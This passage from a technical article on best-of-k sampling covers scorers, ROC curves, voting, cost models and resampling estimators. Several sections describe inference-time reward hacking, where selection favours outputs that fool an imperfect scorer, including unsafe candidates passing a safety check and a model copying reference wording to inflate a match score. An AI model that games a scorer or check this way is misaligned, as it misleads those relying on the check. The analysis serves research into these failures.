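where T′(0) is the slope of the curve at its lower left end, when the curve starts from the origin. The slope is the ratio of correct to wrong candidates at the very top of the score range, after adjusting for how common each is. Two scorers can thus perform equally well at small k and very differently at large k.

Dorner and colleagues saw this on a grade-school maths problem. They drew 1,000 answers from a small Qwen model and had different models score them. Best-of-k accuracy was almost identical for all the scorers up to k = 3 and then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set of such problems, a 4-billion-parameter scorer and a 32-billion-parameter scorer also performed the same at low k but differed clearly at higher k. A user who compares scorers at k = 2 or 3 to save money may therefore choose the wrong one for k = 50.

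They also compared best-of-k with *rejection sampling*, a term they use more narrowly than OpenAI does. The program draws candidates one at a time and returns the first that scores above a threshold. If a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct, so that the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-k for the same average number of draws. With the p = 0.7 checker, returning the first accepted candidate takes 1.44 draws on average and gives an error of 4.3%, while best-of-4 takes four draws and gives 5.0%. Both methods approach the same error floor, so a weak scorer limits both.

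If the scorer's ROC curve is concave, the accuracy of best-of-k never falls as k grows. So when each candidate is either right or wrong, more draws can lower accuracy only if some range of scores contains a larger share of wrong candidates than a lower range does.

### When the highest score goes to a worse output

Learned scorers such as reward models often have that problem. Selecting the top score favours candidates whose scores are too high, just as the winner of an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Economists call the auction effect the winner's curse, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison.

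Overestimation alone doesn't make outputs worse. Suppose that true quality and the scorer's error are independent and both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of ten candidates then scores 2.18 above the mean, and its true quality is 1.09 above the mean. With an exact scorer, the gain would be 1.54. The score exaggerates the improvement by a factor of two, but the real improvement keeps growing with k. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which adding the same constant to every score makes all of them wrong but doesn't change which candidate the program chooses.

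More draws make the result worse when the scorer's mistakes are concentrated at the top. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-k as a contest between the highest-scoring correct candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one. If correct candidates have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones have μ_w and σ_w, accuracy first rises and then falls when μ_c > μ_w but σ_w > σ_c. The average decides the contest at small k, and the spread decides it at large k. The wrong side catches up at roughly

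k* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Suppose that correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Then k* is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, k* is about 3,000. This small difference in spread is hard to detect in a modest sample of scores, so the formula is better for explaining why the turn happens than for predicting the k at which it happens. Yano and colleagues show that even when the top-scoring draw is almost certain to be correct at large k, the error on a single prompt falls only roughly as a power of k, whereas with an exact scorer it would fall exponentially.

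Mistakes among the highest-scoring candidates can also be too rare to affect a scorer's average accuracy. Suppose that 1% of candidates have a fault that earns them the highest possible score. A test on a few hundred ordinary outputs would show the scorer to be right 99% of the time, but 63% of batches of a hundred contain at least one such candidate, which the program returns. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Best-of-Majority*. In the worst case, the quality that best-of-k loses to scoring mistakes grows in proportion to √k times the scorer's typical error, until the loss reaches its maximum.

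Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, used those to select outputs, and tracked the large model's score. Optimizing the small models' scores too far could lower the large model's score. This set-up made it easy to measure true quality at many values of k, but only as estimated by the large model.

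Khalaf and colleagues proved that as k grows, expected true quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. It can therefore improve steadily, improve then decline, decline then improve, or decline steadily. Later theory is often taken to mean that a decline is inevitable, but this theorem does not imply that. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rise and fall as inevitable and cites Khalaf and colleagues.

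Even that claim is too strong, because they state it for any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose that outputs are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-k then returns a good output 40% of the time at k = 1, 61% at k = 3, 7% at k = 30 and 95% at k = 3,000, so the success rate rises, falls and rises again. The theorem holds if quality rises and then falls as the score increases. That is a reasonable guess for many reward models, but users would have to check it on their own data.

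If there is a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, can estimate the best k from a set of outputs that have both scores and true quality ratings. They also suggest softer versions of selection, such as soft best-of-k, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A lower λ gives the top score less influence. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that this softening helps most when the scorer is poor. With a good scorer, it loses some of the gain.

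### How far selection moves from the generator

To compare selection methods, researchers need to measure how far each one shifts the distribution of outputs away from the generator's own. OpenAI uses the *KL divergence*, which is the average of log(p/q) over delivered outputs, where p is the probability that the method delivers a given output and q is the probability that a single draw produces it.

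For best-of-k, this has a simple formula. Let u be the fraction of the generator's outputs that score below a given one. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of k it has density k·u^(k−1), which is also the ratio between the two probabilities. The divergence is the average of log(k·u^(k−1)), or log k + (k − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/k, so

KL = log k − (k − 1)/k

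The formula assumes that no two candidates have the same score; otherwise it is an upper bound. It gives 0.64 at k = 4, 1.8 at k = 16 and 3.6 at k = 100. Each doubling of k eventually adds about 0.69, so by this measure the distribution of selected outputs stays fairly close to the generator's even when k is very large.

A small KL divergence limits how much the expected quality can change, for better or worse. Aminian and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that it can't rise by more than √(KL/2) times the maximum quality. For an error between 0 and 1, best-of-4 can therefore lower the expected error by at most 0.56. From k = 20 onward, the limit is above 1, so it no longer restricts the possible reduction.

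A small divergence doesn't guarantee that the gain is real, either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not especially rare, some ways of choosing outputs get arbitrarily high scores with no more real value than the unmodified model, despite a penalty on divergence. If the errors are light-tailed, as in the normal example above, loosening the penalty brings real gains.

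### The dispute over whether best-of-k is optimal

*Exponential tilting* gives the highest expected score for a given divergence. It multiplies each output's probability by exp(β × score) and rescales. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that best-of-k matches tilting exactly only if the scores follow a particular exponential distribution. In a simplified model of text, the per-token difference between the two methods also shrinks as outputs grow longer. Tilting needs the probability of every possible output, so best-of-k is a practical substitute when the score is accurate.

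When the score is inaccurate, whether best-of-k is optimal depends on how one measures success. Sriraman and Block describe a 2025 analysis by Huang and colleagues, who assumed that the reward model has a small mean squared error on typical outputs and measured success by expected true reward. By that measure, best-of-k is suboptimal and does worse than a more complicated version that penalises outputs the generator rarely produces.

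Sriraman and Block measure success by *win rate*, the probability that a judge prefers the delivered output to an ordinary one. They argue that this is closer to how developers train and test reward models, since people usually compare two outputs instead of scoring each one. If the reward model usually ranks two outputs correctly, best-of-k with a well-chosen k is optimal, and Huang and colleagues' version can do arbitrarily worse. The two results don't contradict each other, because their assumptions and goals differ. In both analyses, too large a k does harm, and Sriraman and Block propose a penalised version whose guarantee doesn't weaken as k grows.

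The dispute mostly disappears for pass/fail constraints, because win rate and expected reward are then effectively the same. Huang and colleagues also found best-of-k optimal in that case if k is well chosen. For graded violation error, expected reward is the better measure. A method that lowers error by 0.01 relative to an ordinary draw in 90% of cases and raises it by 0.5 in the rest has an excellent win rate, but it raises the average error by 0.041. Win rate makes more sense for qualities such as style, which have no natural unit.

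### Choosing the most common answer

Without a scorer, a program can return the most common answer among the k candidates, a method called *majority voting* or self-consistency. This works only for tasks with a short final answer, such as a number, because two 300-word rewrites are almost never identical.

Bay and Yearick show that voting has its own limit, the *modal ceiling*. As k grows, the vote settles on the generator's most common answer to each prompt, so accuracy approaches the share of prompts on which that answer is correct. For example, a model might answer a prompt correctly 30% of the time, give one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and give various other wrong answers the rest of the time. With many draws, coverage on that prompt approaches 100%, but the accuracy of the vote approaches zero.

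In the log of 500 maths problems that Bay and Yearick used to check independence, the coverage of 256 attempts was 88%. Voting accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 attempts, compared with 27% for a single attempt. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. On many of the others, voting still succeeded because the wrong answers were scattered, so the correct one was the most common.

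### Combining votes and scores

Voting ignores the scores, and best-of-k ignores how often an answer appears. Two methods from 2025 use both.

*Best-of-Majority*, from Di and colleagues, discards every answer whose share of the candidates is below a threshold, then returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. Their reasoning is that a reward model's scores are less reliable for outputs the generator rarely produces, because the model was trained on few examples of them. The threshold therefore removes rare answers that score highly by mistake. Di and colleagues tested the method with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from a US mathematics competition, using 100 to 2,000 candidates. Ordinary best-of-k tended to get worse as the number of candidates grew, while Best-of-Majority stayed roughly level and beat both best-of-k and voting from 200 candidates upwards. The drawback is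 that the threshold also discards correct answers that the generator rarely produces. At their threshold of 0.5%, an answer needed more than ten appearances among 2,000 candidates, so the method can't find a correct answer that appears once in a thousand draws, which ordinary best-of-k might find with a very large k.

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) uses the bootstrap to choose an answer. With an imperfect scorer, the outcome of best-of-k varies by chance. On about 175 of 500 maths questions, best-of-64 succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. If the correct answer is the most likely result, running best-of-k many times and taking the most common answer would find it, but this would take a lot of computation. The method instead resamples one pool of N candidates. It draws m of them with replacement, records the highest-scoring answer, repeats this thousands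 of times and returns the answer recorded most often.

Suppose a pool has ten candidates and the highest-scoring one is wrong, while the second and third both give the correct answer. With m = 3, the top candidate wins whenever it appears in the resample, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The second wins 22% of the time and the third 17%, so the correct answer gets at least 39% of the votes. That is enough to beat the top candidate's answer if no lower-ranked candidate gives the same wrong answer.

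With m = 10, the top candidate would appear in 65% of the resamples and so always win the vote. For large pools with m = N, it would appear in about 63%, so the method would always return the same answer as ordinary best-of-k. The resamples must therefore be smaller than the pool. Rakhsha and colleagues found that m = √N works about as well as a more elaborate rule for choosing m.

With 128 candidates per question, Majority-of-the-Bests improved on best-of-k in 25 of 30 combinations of model, reward model and benchmark. With a small Qwen model and one of the reward models, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 70.0% on MATH-500 and from 49.0% to 56.5% on chemistry questions, but fell slightly, from 77.7% to 77.4%, on common-sense questions. The largest gain on MATH-500 was from 51.6% to 62.9%, with a Llama model. Adding up the scores of all candidates with the same answer also reached 62.9% in that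 case, so resampling had no advantage over this simpler method.

Majority-of-the-Bests has a ceiling similar to that of voting. If the most likely winner of best-of-m is wrong, the method returns that wrong answer almost every time, while ordinary best-of-k would sometimes return a correct one by luck.

### Violations that the scorer does not measure

A prompt often contains more constraints than the scorer checks. For the news article, a program might score length and reading level but not whether the rewrite keeps every important fact. Best-of-k can also raise or lower the error on the unmeasured constraint, depending on how that error relates to the score.

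Let h(u) be the share of candidates with a given unmeasured fault among those at score quantile u. Since the kept candidate's quantile has density k·u^(k−1), the fault rate after selection is

∫ h(u) · k·u^(k−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. If the fault is unrelated to the score, h is constant and the rate stays the same for every k. Otherwise, it moves towards the rate among the highest-scoring candidates. Suppose that 10% of all rewrites omit an important fact, but 25% of those in the top tenth of scores do, because leaving something out is an easy way to meet a word limit. If the rate is the same across the other nine tenths, it rises to 18% of delivered rewrites at k = 8 and 24% at k = 32. Over the same range, the measured error keeps falling.

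A fault that affects a share q of candidates can affect at most 1 − (1 − q)^k of the delivered outputs, because an output can have the fault only if at least one of its k candidates does. For a fault in one candidate per thousand, this limit is 0.8% at k = 8 but 63% at k = 1,000. A small k is therefore fairly safe against rare faults that nobody thought to check for.

A scorer that catches more errors can also improve qualities it doesn't measure. Stroebl and colleagues asked models in the prompt to follow a naming style for variables and a maximum line length, which the unit tests didn't check. For every model and every measure, wrong programs that passed the tests followed these rules less well than correct programs did. Better tests would therefore have improved the style of the delivered code too, by rejecting more of the wrong programs.

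A score can also rise without any improvement in the task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case from automatic prompt rewriting in which one change raised the measured match between a model's explanations and the reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the references' wording and was no more precise at finding defects. Best-of-k can select for the same imitation if some candidates happen to contain the right phrases.

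Adding a separate check for the missing constraint helps, but its mistakes can combine with the scorer's. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a program that removes candidates that fail a safety check and then returns the remaining one with the highest reward. Some unsafe candidates pass the check, and errors in the reward model can then give them the highest reward. Suppose that 5% of candidates are unsafe and the check misses a tenth of those, so that one candidate in 200 is both unsafe and accepted. A batch of 100 then contains at least one such candidate 39% of the time, and if the reward model scores unsafe answers above safe ones, the program will return an unsafe answer. Reducing that 39% to 1% would require a check that misses only one unsafe candidate in 500.

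## What the extra samples cost

The curves so far have k on the horizontal axis, but a user's bill, waiting time and electricity use don't always rise in proportion to k.

### The bill for one delivered output

Let I be the cost of reading the prompt, G the cost of writing one candidate and V the cost of checking it. If the program sends k separate requests, the model reads the prompt k times, and one delivered output costs

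k(I + G + V)

If the server reads the prompt once and shares the result among the candidates, the cost is

I + k(G + V)

Sharing one prompt among all the candidates saves a lot when the prompt is long. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, each answer has 300, and an output token costs four times as much as an input token. Excluding the cost of checking the answers, eight separate requests cost eight times as much as one, but eight candidates with a shared prompt cost only 1.75 times as much. If the prompt is only as long as one answer, sharing it saves at most 20%.

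The cost of a check varies even more. A word count takes almost no compute, but a model acting as judge has to read the candidate and often reasons before it gives a verdict. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2026) found that a yes/no check by GPT-6 Astra on arithmetic steps used 0.874 times as many tokens as solving the step. At that rate, best-of-8 uses as many tokens as about 15 unchecked answers.

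### Which unit to count in

Counting samples works as a measure of compute when only k changes, but it can mislead when the methods differ. *Sketch-and-Verify* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) compared 100 ordinary samples per programming problem with 100 samples that each filled in an outline the model had written first. The ordinary samples took about 60,000 tokens and the outlined ones about 86,000.

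Token counts account for length, but a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model. Dollars are therefore the better unit for comparing models priced by the token, and they can also include the cost of the checker. But prices change, so a dollar comparison can go out of date while the token counts stay valid.

For people who run a model on their own hardware, time and energy matter more. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) measured both for Qwen2.5-Coder models in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*. Drawing 50 candidates instead of one took the 7-billion-parameter model 8.9 times as long on MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks. Across models and benchmarks, drawing 50 used 6.9 to 18.6 times as much energy as drawing one. Both increases are well below the 50-fold increase in samples.

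### Drawing candidates in parallel

Parallel draws are cheap in time because of how a graphics chip generates text. For every token, it has to read all of the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve many candidates. Galanti and colleagues describe this with a simple model. For B sequences at once, the time for one token each is the larger of

b·P/β (reading the weights) and 2·B·P/F (doing the arithmetic)

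where P is the number of parameters, b the bytes per parameter, β the memory bandwidth and F the number of operations per second. The two are equal when B = b·F/(2β). With 16-bit weights, this is about 153 sequences on Nvidia's A100 chip and 290 on its B200. Below that number, an extra candidate adds almost no time.

Measured times rise sooner than the simple model predicts. On the B200, the 7-billion-parameter model took 1.35 times as long for four candidates as for one, 1.73 times for eight and 3.1 times for sixteen. The test workloads had 40 to 60 prompts. If the server ran all the prompts together, eight candidates per prompt made at least 320 sequences, which would explain why the time rises faster beyond eight. The simple model also leaves out the memory traffic for each candidate's own text and the wait for the longest candidate to finish.

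This spare capacity exists only if nobody else is using the chip. With N prompts running at once, the limit applies to the total of N·k samples, so a provider with many customers can fill the capacity with their requests. A user who pays by the token gets no discount for drawing samples in parallel, apart from any saving on the prompt.

### Stopping at the first acceptable candidate

With a pass/fail check, the program can draw candidates one at a time, stop at the first that passes and give up after k. It makes the j-th draw only if the first j − 1 candidates all failed, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(j−1). Adding these probabilities for j from 1 to k gives the expected number of draws:

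1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(k−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p

Drawing candidates one at a time and stopping at the first that passes an exact check takes (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p draws on average, where p is the probability that each independent draw satisfies the constraints. With p = 0.3 and k = 8, this is 3.1 draws instead of 8. The failure rate is 6% either way, because both methods fail only when all eight candidates would fail. If the check is inexact, p in this formula is the probability that the check accepts a candidate, whether good or bad.

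Stopping early saves little on hard prompts. With p = 0.02 and k = 8, the program still makes 7.5 draws on average. In the earlier example where half the prompts had p = 0.5 and half had p = 0.02, a limit of ten gives an average of 2.0 draws on an easy prompt and 9.1 on a hard one. The hard prompts use 82% of the draws, and most of these prompts still fail.

For graded error, stopping early raises the expected error. If the generator produces the ten rewrites of the running example with equal probability, best-of-8 has an expected error of 0.094. If the program instead stops at the first rewrite within the tolerance of 0.20, and returns the best of the eight if none is, the expected error is 0.124, with 3.1 draws on average. A fixed k needs five draws to match that error.

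Dorner and colleagues' comparison favoured stopping over best-of-k, but they note that stopping is hard to run in parallel and that the user controls the budget only indirectly, through the threshold. With p = 0.3 and a limit of eight, the user waits for 3.1 generations on average and sometimes for all eight. A compromise is to draw four candidates at once and another four only if none passes. This takes 5.0 draws on average, but the user waits for only one round about three-quarters of the time and never for more than two.

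### When no candidate passes

If every candidate fails, the program can return the one with the lowest error or return nothing. For most graded constraints it makes sense to return the lowest-error candidate, since a 210-word summary is still useful when the limit was 200. If a violation makes the output useless or harmful, it's better to return nothing. This lowers the *yield*, the share of prompts that get an output. With an exact check, the yield is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single candidate passes.

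For a single prompt type with an exact check, the expected number of draws divided by the yield is 1/p draws per delivered output, whatever the limit k. A higher limit therefore produces outputs for more prompts without changing the number of draws per delivered output. When prompts vary in difficulty, that number rises with the limit. In the example with p = 0.5 and p = 0.02, it is 3.8 with a limit of one, 9.4 with a limit of ten and 24 with a limit of 100.

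Studies differ in how they handle tasks where no draw passes the check, and this affects their error rates. Dorner and colleagues stopped after 25 draws and counted an empty result as wrong. Galanti and colleagues always returned a candidate, choosing the one with the highest average token log-probability if none passed the visible tests. With eight attempts by the 7-billion-parameter model, none passed on 6% of MBPP+ tasks and 55% of tasks in LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems. With fifty attempts, the LiveCodeBench figure was still 39%. A program that fails a visible test is wrong unless the test itself is wrong, so returning nothing on those tasks would have lost very few correct answers.

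### Paying for more checks instead of more draws

More draws can't push the error below the floor set by the checker's false acceptances. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, lower that floor by checking each candidate several times. In their method, which they presented at a workshop in August 2026 and call repeated checking with regeneration, a generator proposes an output and m copies of a checking model vote on it independently. If at least r of them approve, the program delivers the output. Otherwise the generator writes a new one, with no limit on the number of attempts. (They write n and k for m and r.)

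In Watts and Sokol's maths task, GPT-4o-mini solved a problem about a quadratic equation. A scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer, and the model replied again. The second reply was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. Fifty checkers judged each final answer without seeing the conversation. They approved correct answers 73% of the time and wrong ones 21% of the time. One check cost 0.29 times as much as producing the answer.

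They estimate the method's failure rate and cost in two ways. The simpler estimator uses only average approval rates. Let b be the share of bad candidates, c the cost of one check relative to one generation, and a the approval rate of good candidates. A good candidate then passes the vote with probability

P_good = Σ C(m, i) · a^i · (1 − a)^(m−i), summed over i from r to m

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m checkers. P_bad is the same sum with the approval rate of bad candidates. The estimates are

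failure rate = b·P_bad / (b·P_bad + (1 − b)·P_good)

cost = (1 + m·c) / (b·P_bad + (1 − b)·P_good)

The first formula is the floor from the previous section, with the vote replacing the single check. On the maths task, one checker gives a failure rate of 32% and uses 3.2 generations per delivered answer. Requiring approval from at least three of six checkers lowers the failure rate to 15.5% and uses about 6.4 generations. Doubling the generations in this way roughly halves the failure rate, whereas any number of extra draws with one check each would leave it at 32%.

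This estimator's weakness is that it treats all bad responses alike. Suppose checkers approve half of the bad responses 40% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. The average is still about 21%, but the share of bad responses that pass the six-checker vote rises from 11% to 23%, and the failure rate rises from 15.5% to 28%. Watts and Sokol's other estimator therefore uses a separate approval rate for each sampled response to calculate its chance of passing, then divides the sum of these chances for bad responses by the sum for all responses. Estimating all these approval rates takes more data.

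The estimators were tested on the maths task and on a customer-service task. For each task, the method ran with six checkers until it had delivered 1,000 outputs. In the customer-service task, an older model had to keep a detail of its instructions confidential, and it failed 22% of the time without checks.

| | Average approval rates | Separate approval rates | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths task, failure rate | 15.5% | 17.2% | 15.6% |
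| Maths task, cost in generations | 6.42 | 6.48 | 6.61 |
| Customer-service task, failure rate | 2.2% | 4.2% | 3.2% |

The 95% intervals for the observed failure rates are 13.4% to 17.8% and 2.3% to 4.5%. The simpler estimator slightly underestimated the failure rate on the customer-service task, which is expected if some bad responses pass the checkers more often than others. Otherwise, both estimators did well for such small samples, though each task used only one prompt.

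Watts and Sokol state that they required four approvals out of six, but their figures fit a threshold of three, a correction that matters to anyone copying the set-up. With four approvals, the formula for the maths task predicts a failure rate of 3.7% and an acceptance rate of 31%. The program actually accepted 1,000 of 2,405 answers, or 42%, which is close to the 43% that the formula predicts with three.

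To choose m and r, they calculated the compute and failure rate for many combinations and kept those that no other combination beat on both. When the logarithm of the failure rate is plotted against compute, these lie close to a straight line. For the maths task, each tenfold reduction in failures takes another 3.84 generations according to the simpler estimator and 9.91 according to the other. A straight line is plausible because the chance that a bad answer gets enough votes falls exponentially with panel size, while the compute needed for the votes grows only linearly.

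Requiring a majority of a large panel can take less compute than requiring unanimity in a small one. Zhao and colleagues show that when a candidate must pass all t checks, the compute needed is (1 + t·c) divided by the probability that it passes. With the approval rates from the maths task, three unanimous checkers give a failure rate of 3.6% and use as much compute as 12.3 generations. Requiring four approvals out of six gives a failure rate of 3.7% and uses as much as 8.8 generations. The unanimous panel uses more because it rejects 61% of the correct answers, and the program has to generate replacements.

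Watts and Sokol also suggest running the checkers one after another and stopping once the result is certain. When three of the six checkers must approve an output, this reduces the average number of checks on the maths task from 6 to 4.5. The total cost falls by 16% and the program delivers the same outputs, but the user waits longer.

### Why one failure in a trillion is out of reach

Watts and Sokol extend their lines to a failure rate of one in a trillion. For the maths task, they estimate that reaching this rate would cost about 50 times as much as an unchecked answer by the simpler estimator and 109 times as much by the other. They prove that failures eventually fall exponentially with cost if the output that checkers approve most often is good.

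The proof requires this condition because the threshold has to lie between the approval rates of the best good output and the most convincing bad one. Suppose those rates are 90% and 80%. With a large enough panel and a threshold of 85%, the good output nearly always passes and the bad one almost never does. If the rates are reversed, any threshold strict enough to reject the bad output also rejects every good one, and a stricter threshold makes failures more common.

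The condition held in both of their samples, but those contained at most 100 outputs. Suppose one candidate in a million contains a mistake that the checkers approve as often as a correct answer. A sample of 100 would almost certainly miss it, and the failure rate would level off at a few in a million however many checkers voted. That is over a million times the extrapolated rate. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the condition when the number of possible outputs is so large.

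Dorner and colleagues proved a related result, that measuring a fixed scorer's accuracy at small budgets can't establish whether it will eventually become perfect or fall to zero as the budget grows. The straight line is therefore useful for choosing m and r only within the range that a test can reach. A few thousand outputs can support a claim of about one failure in a thousand, but a claim of one in a trillion would require trillions of outputs.

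### A small model with many samples, or a larger one with a single sample

The money for extra draws could instead pay for a better model. Galanti and colleagues compared eight attempts by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder with one attempt by the 32-billion-parameter version. For the smaller model, an automated selector ran some of each task's tests and chose among the candidate programs that passed. Held-out tests were then used to check whether the chosen program was correct.

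| Benchmark | Small model, eight attempts | Large model, one attempt | Small model's speed relative to the large one | Large model's energy use relative to the small one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0× | 1.9× |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2× | 2.4× |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9× | 6.7× |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3× | 1.3× |

The smaller model also needed less than a quarter of the memory. The models date from 2024. The comparison favours the smaller one because only it used the visible tests. With eight attempts and the same tests, the large model reached 81.8% on MBPP+ but had no advantage on HumanEval+. When the small model, compressed to 4-bit weights, had to write its own tests, its score with eight attempts was 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points below the large model's score with one.

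Extra draws can replace model size only if the small model can solve the same tasks. On three of the four benchmarks, coverage with 50 attempts differed by at most 2.4 points between models with 3 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger models mainly solved the same tasks more reliably. On LiveCodeBench, coverage ranged from 30% to 43%, so the larger models also solved tasks that the smallest did not. Even with a perfect scorer choosing among its 50 attempts, the smallest model would have solved only 30% of the tasks, slightly more than the 27% the largest model solved in one attempt.

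The result also depends on the hardware. On two Apple computers, a smaller model was faster than the 14-billion-parameter version whenever it matched that model's accuracy in four attempts or fewer. On LiveCodeBench the 3-billion-parameter model needed sixteen attempts, which took almost twice as long on the M3 Max chip as the larger model's single attempt. Galanti and colleagues also compared a 27-billion-parameter model with a version compressed to about one bit per weight. Four attempts by the compressed model took longer than one by the original on the M3 Max, but were about 1.6 times as fast on the newer M5 Pro.

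Jiang and colleagues found the opposite result when they measured cost in money. They took 19 HumanEval+ problems that Google's cheap Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had failed and tried different ways of spending more on them. A hundred draws from Flash Lite solved 10 problems, at $0.0023 per problem. Choosing by a vote over the programs' outputs raised this to 13. Gemini 3 Flash, which cost five times as much per token, solved 17 with a single answer to each, at $0.00011 per problem, or about a twentieth of the cost of the hundred draws. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved 17, but cost 17 times as much as Gemini 3 Flash.

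Nineteen problems is a small sample, and they were selected because Flash Lite failed them, which biases the comparison against it. But the ranking is the same on the full benchmark, where a vote among 100 Flash Lite programs scored 92.7% and one answer from Flash scored 96.3%. One reason Flash Lite still trailed is that its programs were too similar. In a related measurement of Gemini models, 50 programs for the same problem showed only 1.2 to 1.5 distinct behaviours on average. When Jiang and colleagues had Flash Lite list different strategies first and then write programs for each, it solved 15 of the 19 problems with 100 candidates. This is no longer best-of-k sampling, and at $0.0028 per problem it still cost more than Flash and solved fewer problems.

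The different units explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Flash Lite is a fifth of the price of Flash, so five draws from it cost as much as one from Flash. On Galanti and colleagues' hardware, eight parallel attempts on MBPP+ took only 1.73 times as long as one. At per-token prices proportional to model size, eight answers from their 7-billion-parameter model would have cost about 1.75 times as much as one equally long answer from their 32-billion-parameter model. Best-of-k with a small model therefore makes most sense for someone with a good set of tests and a private machine that would otherwise be idle.

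Users can also spend the extra computation on longer reasoning. Galanti and colleagues compared eight ordinary attempts with one attempt by a reasoning version of the same Qwen model. On MBPP+, accuracy was almost equal, and the eight attempts took less than half the time. On HumanEval+, the single reasoning attempt was faster and more accurate (91.2% against 89.9%). On LiveCodeBench, the eight attempts were 1.3 points more accurate but took slightly longer.

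## Estimating the curve by resampling one pool

The direct way to estimate the trade-off curve is to run best-of-k many times for each k, drawing new candidates each time. With 100 runs at each k from 1 to 64, that takes 208,000 candidates per prompt. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an early OpenAI model that searched the web to answer questions, calls this approach very wasteful, because each run of k answers produces a single number that is used only in the estimate for that k.

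One pool per prompt is enough because the candidates are independent draws from the same generator. Any four candidates picked from a pool of ten, without regard to their errors or scores, test best-of-4 as fairly as four new ones would. The ten rewrites in the running example contain 210 sets of four and 45 sets of eight, so we can estimate the error for every k up to 10 without generating more. This does not work when k exceeds the pool size, and Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists in that case.

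The argument fails if the items in the pool are not independent attempts at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that apply the pass@k formula to the test cases of a single program instead of to separate programs. Ten tests of one program show how thoroughly it was checked, but they don't show what a second attempt would produce.

In one method from *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), a model wrote programs in generations of twenty and was given three programs from the previous generation before it wrote the next. Gideoni and colleagues ran six separate trials of ten generations each. Because later programs depended on earlier ones, they resampled whole trials and kept the order of the generations within each.

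### The resampling algorithm

1. For each prompt, generate n candidates with the same settings. Record the score and the true violation error of each.
2. Pick a value of k no larger than n, and draw k of the n candidates at random.
3. Keep the drawn candidate with the best score.
4. Record its true error, which may differ from what the score suggests.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times and average the recorded errors.
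6. Average the results over all prompts, then move on to the next k.

For the ten rewrites, with an exact scorer and k = 4, averaging 1,000 draws of four different candidates typically gives a value within about 0.002 of the unlimited-draw average, and averaging 10,000 gives one within about 0.001. Extra draws take almost no compute because they only resample stored numbers. They reduce the simulation noise but not the uncertainty from which ten rewrites the generator produced.

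The draws in step 2 have to stay within one prompt. Pooling candidates across prompts would let an easy prompt's successes replace a hard prompt's failures, which makes the curve fall too fast. This is the same mistake as putting the average p into the failure formula.

The horizontal axis can also show money. Gideoni and colleagues generated 2,000 independent programs for each of nine mathematical problems to find out how often plain random sampling would match ShinkaEvolve, a more complicated system in which language models revise earlier programs. For each budget up to $20, they divided the budget by the average cost of a program to get k, then calculated the chance that k programs drawn from the 2,000 would include one at least as good as ShinkaEvolve's best at that budget. They had only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem because the experiments were expensive, so their plots compare an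 average over many possible runs with a single run that may have been lucky or unlucky.

### Why a single path is a noisy substitute

A common shortcut is to take the candidates in the order in which they arrived and plot the best error among the first k. Suppose the ten rewrites arrived in this order:

0.36, 0.12, 0.52, 0.27, 0.44, 0.22, 0.70, 0.31, 0.05, 0.18

The best error so far is 0.36 at k = 1, 0.12 from k = 2 to k = 8, and 0.05 at k = 9. With an exact scorer, each draw lowers the best error by no more on average than the one before, so the true curve can't stay flat and then drop. If the 0.05 rewrite had come first, the same pool would have given a flat line at 0.05.

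At k = 4, the path's value varies widely between orderings, with a mean of 0.123 and a standard deviation of 0.074. The path can also look deceptively smooth, because each point reuses the candidates from the previous point. Across ten candidates, it improves only about twice on average after the first draw.

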